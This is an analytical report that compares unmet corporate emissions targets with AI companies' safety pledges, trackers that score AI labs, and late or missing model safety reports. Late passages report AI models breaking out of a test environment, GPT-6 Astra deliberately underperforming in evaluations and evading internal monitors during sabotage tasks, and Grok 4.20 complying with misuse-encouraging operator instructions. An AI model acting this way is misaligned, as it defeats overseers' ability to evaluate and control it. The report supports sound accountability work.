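In the 2000s and 2010s, many companies set targets for cutting their emissions by 2020. *Accountability of Corporate Emissions Reduction Targets* (Lu, Kim and Jiang) examined whether 1,041 companies that had reported such a target to CDP, a nonprofit that collects companies' climate data, went on to meet it. It found that 633 met their target and 88 failed. The other 320 had stopped mentioning theirs, and the researchers could not find the outcome anywhere.

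Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025) reports that when 2020 came, the financial statements of Finnair, Finland's national airline, did not mention its old climate target. They instead listed two new ones, to roughly halve emissions by 2025 and to reach net zero by 2045.

Lu and colleagues found sustainability reports for 78 of the 88 companies that missed their targets. Only 26 of these companies acknowledged in their reports that they had not fully met the target, and only 16 used plain words such as "missing". No company issued a press release about a failure, whereas the companies that succeeded issued 12 about their success.

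The press covered three of the 88 failures and none of the disappearances. Trellis' *The consequences of missing emissions targets?* names the three companies as FedEx, Kraft Heinz and Gildan Activewear. All three had admitted the failure themselves, which suggests that journalists were mostly relaying disclosures and not checking targets. After the coverage, the shares of FedEx and Kraft Heinz fell relative to the market, and both companies later faced shareholder proposals on the environment. Two cases are weak evidence, but they would not encourage other companies to admit missed targets.

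The researchers found that missing the targets had no significant effect on share prices, media sentiment, environmental ratings or shareholder proposals for the companies as a group. The penalty was therefore close to zero, even though announcing the same targets years earlier had brought significant gains in media sentiment and environmental ratings (Lu, 2025).

Many of the 320 companies that reported no outcome probably missed their targets. Lu told Trellis that, judging by reported emissions, almost two thirds of the companies whose absolute targets had disappeared had missed them. (An absolute target limits total emissions, as opposed to emissions per unit of output.) Among the 721 companies that did report an outcome, about one in eight had failed. If the two-thirds figure held for all 320, more than a quarter of the whole sample would have missed their targets, whereas reported failures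 make up less than a tenth. Readers would therefore have been right to treat silence as bad news, as the disclosure models recommend, but hardly anyone seems to have been paying attention.

Investors may be less gullible than ratings agencies. Jiang, Kim and Lu (2025), in *Corporate Emissions Target Announcements*, examined 2,417 announcements of new targets and found that share prices tended to fall. They fell further when the disclosure was more credible, and the companies with the worst market reactions later cut their emissions more. This makes sense if investors expected real cuts to cost money. So the reward for announcing a target came from the media and the ratings, and some companies followed through even though the announcement had lowered their share price.

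### From greenwashing to safety-washing

The environmentalist Jay Westerveld coined "greenwashing" in the 1980s to describe hotels that asked guests to reuse their towels for the sake of the environment while saving money on laundry. Writers on online forums about AI risk adapted the word to "safety-washing" in 2022 and early 2023, and at least two seem to have had the idea independently. They used it to mean misleading people into believing that an AI product is safe, or that safety is a high priority for its maker. Their examples included a company that advertises its safety team but gives it little power, and one that talks about safety when it only means keeping a chatbot from being offensive. They worried that a company that had already won public trust this way would have less reason to do expensive safety work.

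Critics can also accuse AI companies of greenwashing in the original, environmental sense. *AI Greenwashing?* (Potasznik, 2026) compares the companies' environmental policies with research on the environmental impact of AI systems. This comparison was possible because environmental scientists had spent years quantifying that impact, but nobody has a comparable figure for how dangerous a company's models are.

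A more basic objection to the idea of safety-washing is that nobody agrees on what good AI safety practice is. One company might focus on filtering harmful requests and another on studying how its models work internally, and each might think the other's work is for show. A critic who accuses either of safety-washing may only be disagreeing with its research priorities.

Environmental researchers have a milder version of this problem. King and Lenox took their toxicity weights from a federal list for reporting accidental spills. Their results correlated at only 0.43 with those from a newer set of weights that the agency behind the list was developing. Still, switching to a third set of weights didn't change their findings, and everyone involved agreed that releasing less arsenic is better. There is no such agreement about whether, for example, a longer list of refused requests makes a catastrophe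 less likely.

The objection is weaker when the accusation is about conduct. If a company promised to test a model before release and didn't, it broke its promise, whether or not the test was any good. Most of what outsiders can establish about AI companies concerns conduct. The disagreement matters when a company did everything it promised and critics still think the promises were irrelevant. Kim's results suggest that public pressure will be weak in those cases, at least until there is more agreement on what to ask for.

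### How far the comparison with AI holds

AI companies seem to face similar incentives. They made their best-known pledges at the White House and at an international summit, where coverage was certain. Companies usually keep or drop a pledge later, with much less publicity. If journalists depend on companies to announce their own failures, as they apparently did with the climate targets, a dropped AI pledge could easily go unnoticed too.

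Adoption without substance also has a parallel in AI. Most of the companies that signed the Seoul commitments have published a frontier safety policy, but some of these policies lack the capability thresholds that the commitments call for. It is too early to tell whether AI policies are also getting vaguer, because the first ones date from 2023, while Kim and colleagues had 25 years of reports.

The largest difference between environmental and AI safety disclosures is in what can be measured. Lu could estimate how many vanished targets had failed because the companies' emissions were still on record. If an AI company quietly drops a promise to keep the risk of catastrophe below some level, there is no measurement to show whether it was keeping that promise. Counting accidents doesn't solve this. King and Lenox rejected that measure even for chemical plants because accidents are too rare to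 be informative, and a catastrophe caused by AI would be rarer still. They also warned that in many industries a study like theirs "would be almost impossible", since theirs covered one of the most closely measured industries in a country with elaborate reporting rules.

The selective disclosure score has the same problem. Trucost could list a railway's 27 pollutants and estimate the damage from each, but nobody can list and weight all the dangers of a frontier model. A reader who knows that a system card covers 22 tests therefore can't tell what share of the total risk they represent. Researchers can still check whether a company did what it promised, such as publishing a document on time. But that resembles checking whether a chemical company had adopted the management practices in Responsible Care, from which outsiders could learn little about its emissions.

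AI policies also change much faster than emissions targets did. A company that announced a 2020 target in 2012 had eight years to meet it or stop mentioning it. Anthropic published nine versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy in under three years, so a promise can disappear before anyone can check whether it was kept. Some of this is reasonable, because a test that was demanding for one generation of models may be trivial for the next, while a tonne of carbon dioxide stays the same. Public revisions also leave more evidence than Finnair's silence did, because outsiders can compare the versions. They then have to decide whether the company learned something or was avoiding a commitment it was about to break, which was rarely a question with emissions targets.

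Finally, the environmental studies could use statistics because they compared hundreds or thousands of companies, but there are very few AI companies. Suppose each of the twelve AI companies with published policies had the same chance of an openly reported failure as the companies with 2020 targets, about 8%. There would still be roughly a one in three chance of seeing no failures, so a clean record would prove little. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger add that in concentrated industries nearly every company tends to adopt a voluntary code at about the same time, which leaves no outsiders to compare with the members.

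There are few enough frontier AI developers that a handful of journalists and researchers can follow every one. If the scrutiny effect that Marquis and colleagues found applies to AI, the most closely watched developers should be the least selective in what they disclose. King and Lenox point to a voluntary programme that reportedly worked, run by the US nuclear power industry's Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. It had even fewer members than Responsible Care, regulation limited competition between them, and a government regulator could inspect a plant and order it to shut down. Frontier AI developers are also few, but they compete hard, and regulators have only recently gained any power to check what they publish.

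## How independent trackers score AI companies

Since 2023, at least six independent projects have scored AI companies on safety or transparency. Some check whether companies kept a particular set of promises. Others grade the wording of safety policies or measure how much a company reveals, and one asks a panel of experts for an overall judgement. Nearly all depend on what the companies choose to publish.

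### Scoring the White House promises

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) came closest to measuring whether companies kept their commitments. It scored sixteen companies on the eight White House commitments. Seven of the companies signed in July 2023, eight more (including IBM, Nvidia and Adobe) signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024.

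The promises are too broad to score directly, so the researchers divided them into 30 yes-or-no indicators. They split the promise to protect model weights into three: whether the company stores the weights securely, has a programme to detect insider threats, and limits access to the staff who need it. They split the promise on public reporting into seven indicators, and the promise to reward outsiders who report weaknesses into two.

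A company earned a point only if the researchers found a document, published by the company before the end of 2024, that showed it had kept its promise. They excluded leaks, press reports and outside analyses, partly so that companies would control their own scores. A company that scored zero may therefore still have kept its promise, because a zero means only that the researchers found no such document.

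Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator and agreed on 363 (76%). Random guessing would have produced agreement roughly half the time, since about half of the final answers were yes. The whole team then settled the other 117, about seven per company, so small differences between companies' scores don't mean much.

OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of the 30 points (83%), and Apple scored lowest, with four (13%). The average was 52% in the full paper, but the shorter conference version gives 53% in its text and 54% in its abstract. The six highest-scoring companies were all members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for frontier AI safety. The first seven signatories averaged 69%, and those that signed in September averaged about 44%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the promises suited the first group's business better.

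Companies scored lowest on their promise to protect model weights. The abstracts of the full paper and the conference version by Wang and colleagues both give an average of 17%, with eleven companies at zero. But the full paper's score table gives Palantir all three points, which leaves ten companies at zero and raises the average to 23%. The conference version also gives 23% in its text. On either count, most of the companies had published too little about how they protect their weights to score any points.

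Some points were easy to get. Watermarking had the highest average, 92%, but that promise covers only audio and images, and companies that make neither automatically received credit on four indicators, worth 13% of the total. All sixteen companies earned a point for joining an information-sharing forum because they belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute. Wang and colleagues also gave credit for constructive steps even when a company was doing something that worked against those steps. For example, Meta's partnerships with child-safety groups earned it the point for protecting children, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

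The scorers judged other claims more strictly than the companies did. Salesforce cited its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for finding security flaws, as evidence that it kept the promise on outside reporting. It got no point because it had not said that the programme covered its AI systems.

The weights also affect the ranking. If every indicator counts equally, public reporting makes up 23% of the score and outside reporting of weaknesses 7%. If each of the eight promises counts equally instead, the average score falls to 49% and Microsoft overtakes Google.

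### Grading the safety policies

The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog nonprofit, graded the sixteen original signatories of the Seoul commitments in February 2025, nine days after their safety policies were due. Ten had not publicly fulfilled every part of the commitment. Six received an F, and the best grade was Anthropic's B-. Even the published policies, including OpenAI's and Microsoft's, had vague thresholds. The grades don't reflect policies published or revised since then.

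SaferAI, a research nonprofit, has published a much more detailed assessment. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores twelve published policies on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Each score runs from 0% to 100%, depending on how fully the policy addresses the criterion. A company that writes "we may consider" a measure scores lower than one that writes "we will". The criteria fall into four groups, each worth a quarter of the total: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governance (who decides and who checks).

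Anthropic came first with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33% and G42, an Emirati company, with 24%. Cohere came last with 8%, and the median was 18%. The scores are low partly because the standard is deliberately demanding, since the older industries had decades to develop their practices. A more useful benchmark is a policy that combines the best existing provision from AI companies on every criterion, which would score 54%, three times the median.

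All twelve companies scored between 0% and 10% on having a process for finding unknown kinds of risk. Seven scored zero on internal audit, and the median score for having a dedicated executive in charge of risk was also zero.

The ranking depends heavily on the governance scores. Averaging only the other three groups would put OpenAI ahead of Anthropic, 33% to 29%, and drop G42 from third to fifth, behind Meta and Google DeepMind. Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI helped write G42's policy, so G42's position warrants some extra caution.

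The study graded version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which Anthropic replaced in February 2026. SaferAI also maintains ratings online and last updated them in July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute.

### Grades from a panel of experts

The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index uses the widest range of evidence. Its July 2026 edition covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six domains, with evidence up to 3 June. The institute's staff collect company documents, results from outside safety benchmarks, press reports and answers to a 35-question survey. Seven outside experts, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, then grade each company in the domains they know about. Each expert decides how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averages the experts' grades within each domain and then averages the six domain grades.

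Anthropic came first with 2.66 on a scale where an A is 4.0, followed by OpenAI (2.28), Google DeepMind (2.01) and Meta (1.32). Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each got a D-, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Scores were lowest in the "existential safety" domain, which covers plans for controlling AI systems that match or exceed human abilities. No company got more than a D+ in that domain.

The survey lets companies fill gaps in the public record, but only five of the nine answered it in 2026: Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) reports that five of eight took part in the previous edition. xAI had answered before but did not in 2026, and it fell from fourth place to seventh. It's hard to say how much of that fall came from not answering, because the experts also criticised xAI for serious failures, such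 as its chatbot Grok reportedly producing sexual images of minors.

Some of the indicators have little to do with a company's own risk practices, such as whether it answered the institute's survey or endorsed a 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. A company could test its models carefully and still disagree with that statement.

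AI Lab Watch, a website by Zach Stein-Perlman, also scored companies on a broad range of evidence, including their safety research and model cards. Stein-Perlman last updated it in September 2025, and a companion site that examined companies' safety claims, AISafetyClaims.org, has not been updated since then either. The Future of Life Institute still uses AI Lab Watch's list of safety research, with newer papers added.

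### Scoring transparency for its own sake

Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index measures only how much companies disclose, so its scores are not safety ratings. The newest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scores thirteen companies on 100 indicators. Many of these cover topics other than risk, such as training data sources, the energy used in training, and how people use the model.

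IBM scored 95, the highest score in the index's history. Writer and AI21 Labs, which also sell mainly to businesses, came next. Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba formed a middle group that averaged 36. Mistral, Midjourney and xAI were at the bottom, with Midjourney and xAI scoring 14 each.

The average transparency score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025, but the drop doesn't show an equal fall in openness. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) added new indicators and raised the bar for several old ones, a change Stanford University (2025) also cautions about when reporting the fall. The set of companies changed too, and the newcomers included the two lowest scorers.

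Some of the decline occurred because companies disclosed less. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025.

The researchers also ask companies to submit a report on their own practices, and those that do tend to score considerably higher. For six companies, including Anthropic, the researchers had to gather the information themselves. The three lowest scorers were all in that group. Not submitting a report may have lowered their scores, or they may have skipped it because they had little they wanted to reveal.

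### How a careful company can score below a careless one

Stanford's index measures disclosure on purpose. The trackers that use documents to judge safety can go wrong in two directions:

| | Company publishes a lot | Company publishes little |
|---|---|---|
| **Good practice** | High score, deserved | Low score, too harsh |
| **Bad practice** | High score, too generous | Low score, deserved |

Suppose a tracker looks for ten safety practices and gives a company one point for each practice it describes publicly.

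- Quiet carries out nine of the ten practices but describes only three. It scores 30%.
- Talkative carries out five and describes all of them. It also describes a sixth, which it has stopped doing. It scores 60%.

If scored on actual practice, Quiet would get 90% and Talkative 50%. To overtake Talkative in the tracker, Quiet would have to describe at least seven of its nine practices. Including press reports would help only a little. A journalist might discover that Talkative had dropped its sixth practice, which would cut its score to 50%, but journalists rarely write about a company that follows safety practices without publicizing them. Leaks and investigations are therefore better at correcting scores that are too high than scores that are too low.

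Stelling and colleagues write that they may underrate companies with strong internal practices but sparse documents, and overrate companies that make detailed commitments but don't keep them. They give xAI, which released its Grok 4 model without a model card, as an example of a company they may overrate. They check only whether a policy describes a process, so a company can score well with a threshold too high to catch a dangerous model. The Future of Life Institute says it has to assume official company reports are truthful and often can't tell poor transparency from poor practice.

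Wang and colleagues note that, apart from the promise on public reporting, the companies never promised to publish evidence of what they did, so a company may have kept its word without showing it. They argue that it is still fair to judge the companies on the public record, because the promises were public and the companies say they support transparency. They add that companies could probably publish more without harming their finances, reputation or security. For example, at least one company met each of the three indicators on model weights, which suggests that companies can say something about security.

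Stelling and colleagues defend their approach similarly. They accept that a detailed commitment can expose a company to legal liability, but say this exposure is part of the accountability safety policies are meant to provide.

These replies justify giving a silent company a low mark for accountability, but they don't show that its practice is bad. How much to infer from silence depends on why a company might stay silent. A company that hired outside experts to test its model has a strong reason to mention it, so silence about outside testing is fairly good evidence that none took place. But a company with an excellent programme for catching insider threats may not want to describe it to potential spies. The 17% score on model weights is therefore much weaker evidence about practice than a similar score on outside testing would be.

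Scoring silence as zero does have one advantage over the activist's approach in Lyon and Maxwell's model, because it never makes silence safer for a company than a partial report.

Expert panels don't always treat silence consistently. In the Future of Life Institute's index, only OpenAI disclosed how its outside testing relates to internal deployment, saying that the testing finished only after a period of broad use inside the company. The institute then recommended that OpenAI assess those risks before broad internal use, but didn't give the other eight companies the same advice. OpenAI still came first in the risk assessment domain, so its candour may have helped it overall. The experts also disagreed about companies with no whistleblowing policy and no known whistleblowing cases. Some saw too little to evaluate, while others noted in the companies' favour that nobody had reported any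 retaliation.

The same index allows a rough check on whether companies that disclose more also have better practices. Its "current harms" domain relies heavily on outside benchmarks and known incidents, while its "information sharing" domain mostly measures openness. With the letter grades converted to numbers, the two domains correlate strongly, at about 0.8 across the nine companies. But most of that correlation comes from the gap between the top three companies and the rest, and among the other six it is only about 0.3. Some experts may also have graded both domains, and an expert who admires a company's openness might grade its harms more leniently.

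Meta ranks fourth overall, but its D- on current harms is below the C- that Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each received. Meta did better in the other domains partly because it has published a safety policy, which neither of those companies has.

### Where the trackers disagree

This table compares ten companies' scores. The White House scores come from the conference version of the study because the full paper's text and tables give different figures for some companies.

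| Company | White House promises (end of 2024) | Safety policy (2025) | AI Safety Index (July 2026) | Transparency index (December 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% | 2.28 | Middle group |
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% | 2.66 | Middle group |
| Google | 77% | 20% | 2.01 | Middle group |
| Microsoft | 73% | 18% | Not scored | Not scored |
| Meta | 67% | 21% | 1.32 | Middle group |
| Amazon | 67% | 18% | Not scored | Middle group |
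| IBM | 53% | Not scored | Not scored | 95 |
| Cohere | 43% | 8% | Not scored | Not scored |
| xAI | Did not sign | 16% | 0.65 | 14 |
| Mistral | Did not sign | No policy | 0.33 | Bottom group |

IBM's results differ the most across the trackers. It is far ahead on transparency but average on the White House promises, and it has no frontier safety policy for SaferAI to grade. A company can be very open about its training data and energy use without saying much about catastrophic risk. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, by contrast, lead on the White House promises, but the five in the transparency index are all in its middle group. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid a very low ranking but have little incentive to aim for a high one.

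The ranking of Google DeepMind and Meta depends on whether the tracker looks only at policy documents. SaferAI, which does, puts Meta ahead by one percentage point. Stelling and colleagues explain that Meta's policy sets out more explicit threat scenarios and more detailed plans for monitoring released models, while Google DeepMind's relies more on phrases such as "if deemed necessary". AI Lab Watch and the Future of Life Institute also count safety research and model cards, and both put Google DeepMind well ahead; AI Lab Watch gave it 20% and Meta 5%. SaferAI's score is probably the better guide to what a company has committed itself to, and the other two are better for its wider safety work.

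xAI does better on paper than elsewhere. Its policy scores 16%, close to the median and level with Nvidia's, because it describes risks and threat scenarios in some detail. On risk treatment, which covers what the company would do about those risks, it scores just 5%. The Future of Life Institute's experts, who also looked at xAI's testing and its record of incidents, gave it a failing grade overall.

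Some of the other differences arise because the studies assessed companies at different times. The White House study ends in December 2024, before most of the Seoul signatories' policies were due. SaferAI's study gave Anthropic's policy the top score before Anthropic rewrote it. The Future of Life Institute's experts graded the company after the rewrite, and one of them wrote that Anthropic's "retreat" from its earlier pledge to pause had undermined safety policies across the industry. Anthropic still came first in the institute's index, but that rank and SaferAI's score shouldn't be combined because they are judgements of two different policies.

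Agreement among the trackers is weaker evidence than it looks, because they aren't fully independent. The Future of Life Institute takes its indicators for safety policies from SaferAI and uses some of SaferAI's evidence, though its own experts do the grading. Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani worked on both the White House study and the transparency index. All the trackers also rely on many of the same company documents, so a misleading system card could raise a company's score in several of them.

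A tracker can also test models directly, so that a company can't raise its score by publishing a longer policy. The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis launched a safety index of this kind on 1 December 2026 (*Toward a safer future*, 2026). It measures how reliably models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. The index combines four public tests with one of the company's own, which checks whether the refusals hold up against common tricks for getting around them. But it measures only how a model responds to requests, so a developer could score well even if it had skipped the tests it promised to run before release or had protected its model weights poorly.

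## Safety reports that were missing, late or incomplete

A promise to publish a report with each major model is the easiest kind to check, because checking requires only the model's launch date, the report's publication date and a copy of the report. Between early 2025 and September 2026, some reports came out on launch day, some came out up to seven weeks later, and OpenAI decided not to write one for GPT-4.1.

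As quoted in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025), the pledges are fairly specific about content but set no deadline. In 2023 the White House signatories agreed to publish reports for all major public releases more powerful than the state of the art at the time. Each report should include the company's safety evaluations, the model's significant limitations, its effects on risks such as bias, and the results of adversarial testing, or attempts to make the model misbehave. At Seoul in 2024, companies also promised to explain how, "if at all", outsiders such as governments take part in assessing the risks.

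### Release dates and report dates

This table counts from the first day customers or partners could use a model, even if the company called the release a preview or a beta.

| Model | Released | Report published | Days between | Company's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Deep Research | Early 2025 | Weeks later | Weeks | Not reported |
| OpenAI GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | With the model | 0 | None needed |
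| Google Gemini 2.5 Pro | Late March 2025 | 16 April 2025 | About 21 | Still experimental, report "forthcoming" |
| OpenAI GPT-4.1 | 14 April 2025 | None planned | – | "Not a frontier model" |
| xAI Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | 20 August 2025 | 42 | Tested internally |
| xAI Grok 4.1 | 17 November 2025 | 17 November 2025 | 0 | None needed |
| OpenAI GPT-5.3-Codex | February 2026 | With the model | 0 | None needed |
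| Google Deep Think update | 12 February 2026 | None of its own | – | Earlier evaluations still applied |
| xAI Grok 4.20 | 17 February 2026 (beta) | 7 April 2026 | 49 | Not reported |
| Google Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19 February 2026 | 19 February 2026 | 0 | None needed |
| OpenAI GPT-5.6 preview | June 2026 | With the model | 0 | None needed |
| xAI Grok 4.5 | 8 July 2026 | 14 July 2026 | 6 | Not reported |
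| OpenAI GPT-5.6 | 9 July 2026 | 9 July 2026 | 0 | None needed |
| OpenAI GPT-5.6 update | 6 August 2026 | 6 August 2026 | 0 | None needed |
| OpenAI GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | 3 September 2026 | 0 | None needed |

The table includes the late reports from 2025 because critics complained about them, so it can't show how often reports are late. Some gaps also depend on what counts as a release. For example, the 49-day gap for Grok 4.20 shrinks or disappears if a public beta doesn't count.

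The pledges don't cover every developer. DeepSeek and Alibaba, for example, would not break one by releasing a model without a report, though users would still lack the information a report provides. Meta published a report for its Llama 4 model in 2025, but critics said it was too short and lacked detail.

### "Still experimental"

Google DeepMind told Fortune on 2 April 2025 that it had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro before release and that a report was on its way. According to *Experts say Gemini 2.5 safety report is too thin* (Gülen, 2025), Google publishes technical reports only for models it considers past the experimental stage. Under the schedule in Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), the company publishes a short model card first, then one detailed technical report for the whole model family after general availability, with separate reports on dangerous capabilities at intervals.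 The public can therefore use a model for months before seeing the fullest account of its safety. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, a longer report appeared in late June, about three months after launch.

The White House wording, as Nolan and Kahn give it, depends on whether a release is public and how powerful the model is, with no exception for experimental releases. They thought Gemini 2.5 Pro was almost certainly covered. Google had advertised that the model "leads common benchmarks by meaningful margins", so it would be hard for Google to argue that the model was behind the state of the art. An early release can also have a timely report. OpenAI, for example, published a full system card for GPT-4.5 even though it called the model a "research preview".

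Google told Fortune that any suggestion it had reneged on its commitments was "inaccurate". It has a case on timing, since its report was three weeks late but the commitments set no deadline. Its case on outside testing is weaker. Google had agreed at Seoul to explain how outsiders were involved, but it didn't answer when Nolan and Kahn asked whether British or American government testers had examined the model. In August 2025, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter accusing the company of "a troubling breach of trust" (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*). Google then replied, five months after the launch, that the UK AI Security Institute and other outside testers had checked Gemini 2.5, and that it was meeting its Seoul commitments.

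The lawmakers asked Google to treat a model as deployed from the day the public can use it, publish reports on a fixed timetable, and name its outside testers and the dates of their tests. With those changes, outsiders could settle most disputes about whether a report was late by checking the dates.

### "Not a frontier model"

OpenAI launched GPT-4.1 on a Monday in April 2025. It had not published a safety report by the next morning, and a spokesperson told TechCrunch that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model, according to an excerpt on AllSides (2025). To support this claim, OpenAI said its reasoning models, such as o3 and o4-mini, beat GPT-4.1 on many benchmarks.

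The pledge probably allows OpenAI to release GPT-4.1 without a safety report. It covers only models more powerful than the state of the art, and a company that has reported on a stronger model has already described the worst its models can do. But OpenAI said that GPT-4.1 outperformed some of its existing models on certain tests, particularly in programming. If a model that was weaker overall were better at hacking, the exception would leave out a report that people needed. OpenAI also decides for itself which of its models are at the frontier.

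### "No new risk"

In February 2026 Google updated Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model that reasons for longer. The new version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract puzzles, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's safety policy calls for new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher describes what happened when the Midas Project asked whether Google had published any such evaluations.

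A Google spokesperson first replied that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. When asked again, Google added that its further safety evaluations had confirmed the model was safe to launch. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a model card. Gallagher infers from the timing that the updated Deep Think had been running on this new model all along, and that Google had pointed users to an evaluation of the older one for seven days. Google's statement that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro contradicts this.

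In the passage that Gallagher quotes, Google promises evaluations but doesn't mention publishing them. If Google did run the extra tests, it may have followed its policy without outsiders being able to tell. Still, it is hard to see a jump from 31% to 85% as anything but a material increase in performance, whichever underlying model was used.

### "We tested it internally"

xAI released Grok 4 with no system card, and said that it had tested the model internally, according to Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*. xAI had signed at Seoul, where the promise was to be open with the public about risk assessments, so testing in private doesn't fulfil it. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) bears the date 20 August, six weeks after the release. It was the company's first model card, according to AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*.

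Google and xAI both said they had run tests before release. A missing report is therefore good evidence that a company was slow to publish, but only weak evidence that it skipped the tests. Grok 4 does seem to have had safety weaknesses to report. Microsoft, which offers the model to its cloud customers, evaluated it and found it less aligned than the other models it offers them, with lower scores on benchmarks for safety and jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals).

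### OpenAI's missing risk tiers

In the most important case of 2026, the reports were on time. On 28 May, OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework, a second policy alongside its Preparedness Framework. It covers four categories of risk: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control, meaning people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Its risk tiers run from 1 to 3.

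In September the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking California's AI safety law at least three times in 2026. The law requires companies to follow their published frameworks. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI assigned no tiers in the system cards for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra. According to the Midas Project, the cards also didn't assess loss of control, because OpenAI had rated the models under its Preparedness Framework, which has no such category. Yet in July OpenAI had disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment.

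OpenAI replied that it was "confident" in its compliance. It said the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks, and that the newer *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how its practices fit particular legal requirements. This is consistent with what OpenAI (2026) wrote when it announced the newer framework in May, so the company didn't invent the defence after the accusation. But the defence doesn't answer the complaint, because in the *Frontier Governance Framework* OpenAI names that document, not the Preparedness Framework, as its framework under the California law. OpenAI was also rewriting the Preparedness Framework in August, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

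The framework's wording supports OpenAI's case better than the company's own reply does, because it contains no plain commitment to publish a tier for each model. It commits OpenAI to estimating risks with tiers "where appropriate and practicable". Stelling and colleagues had already criticised similar phrases in other companies' policies for making it hard to tell whether a commitment was kept. The framework defines no tiers for harmful manipulation, where OpenAI calls its approach "exploratory". OpenAI does promise to publish "details of these assessments", but it may put them "in system cards or in other reporting".

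Readers can also work out some of the tiers for themselves, because the two frameworks overlap:

| Category | Tiers defined | What OpenAI's system cards give instead |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Yes | Astra is "Critical", which closely matches the description of tier 3 |
| CBRN | Yes | GPT-5.6 is "High" for biology and chemistry, which matches tier 2 |
| Harmful manipulation | No | No rating |
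| Loss of control | Yes, mostly provisional | GPT-5.6 is below "High" on AI self-improvement, one part of the category |

The charge is weak for the first three rows and much stronger for the fourth. OpenAI wrote in the framework that it currently estimates how severe and how likely harm from loss of control would be, and that it publishes details of its assessments at launch.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) contains a lot of relevant evidence. It reports that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor. When testers pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes got past the company's internal monitors during sabotage tasks. But in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra drew about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor.

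OpenAI doesn't tell readers whether Astra is a tier 1 or tier 2 model. Under the framework, a tier 2 model works at about the level of a human expert and can "reliably" evade detection across a variety of evaluation methods. Astra "sometimes" evaded the monitors on certain tasks when instructed to. OpenAI is far better placed than its readers to judge which tier that puts Astra in, and the framework links the tiers to OpenAI's decision on whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

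OpenAI may have assigned tiers and recorded them in a separate model report, which the framework also describes. In that case, only the disclosure is missing. The card includes many unflattering results, so OpenAI doesn't seem to have been trying to hide the subject. The simplest explanation is that OpenAI kept writing its system cards to fit the older framework and never added the newer one's categories, though nothing confirms this.

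OpenAI does not appear to have filled the gap afterwards. It recorded four more changes to the Astra card between the accusation and 29 September, covering health results, updated alignment tests and two new appendices, but none of the entries mentions tiers. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from 18 November, describes its safeguards in general terms and arranges them by stage, from research to public release, rather than by the framework's four categories.

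### Faster reports, but not always fuller ones

OpenAI became more punctual. In early 2025 it published one report weeks late and declined to write another. In 2026 all five of its releases in the table had a report on the day of release, including the GPT-5.6 preview, which only a small group of trusted partners could use. It also published one for the August update to GPT-5.6. The new legal duties may have helped, though OpenAI had also published its GPT-4.5 report promptly before they existed.

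xAI's record is less steady. After the delay with Grok 4, it published a card for Grok 4.1 on launch day, took seven weeks over Grok 4.20, and then took six days over Grok 4.5. With Google there are too few releases here to call a trend.

The two xAI cards from 2026 show why speed alone is a poor measure. The slower one, xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), has a section on loss of control. xAI ran an automated audit that put the model in scenarios designed to tempt it into sabotage, deception and other bad behaviour, and compared the results with earlier models. It published some unflattering results, including that Grok 4.20 went along with operator instructions encouraging misuse in 32% of cases, up from 20% for Grok 4.1 and 16% for Grok 4. But although xAI wrote that it gave outside evaluators an early version, it didn't name them or report what they found.

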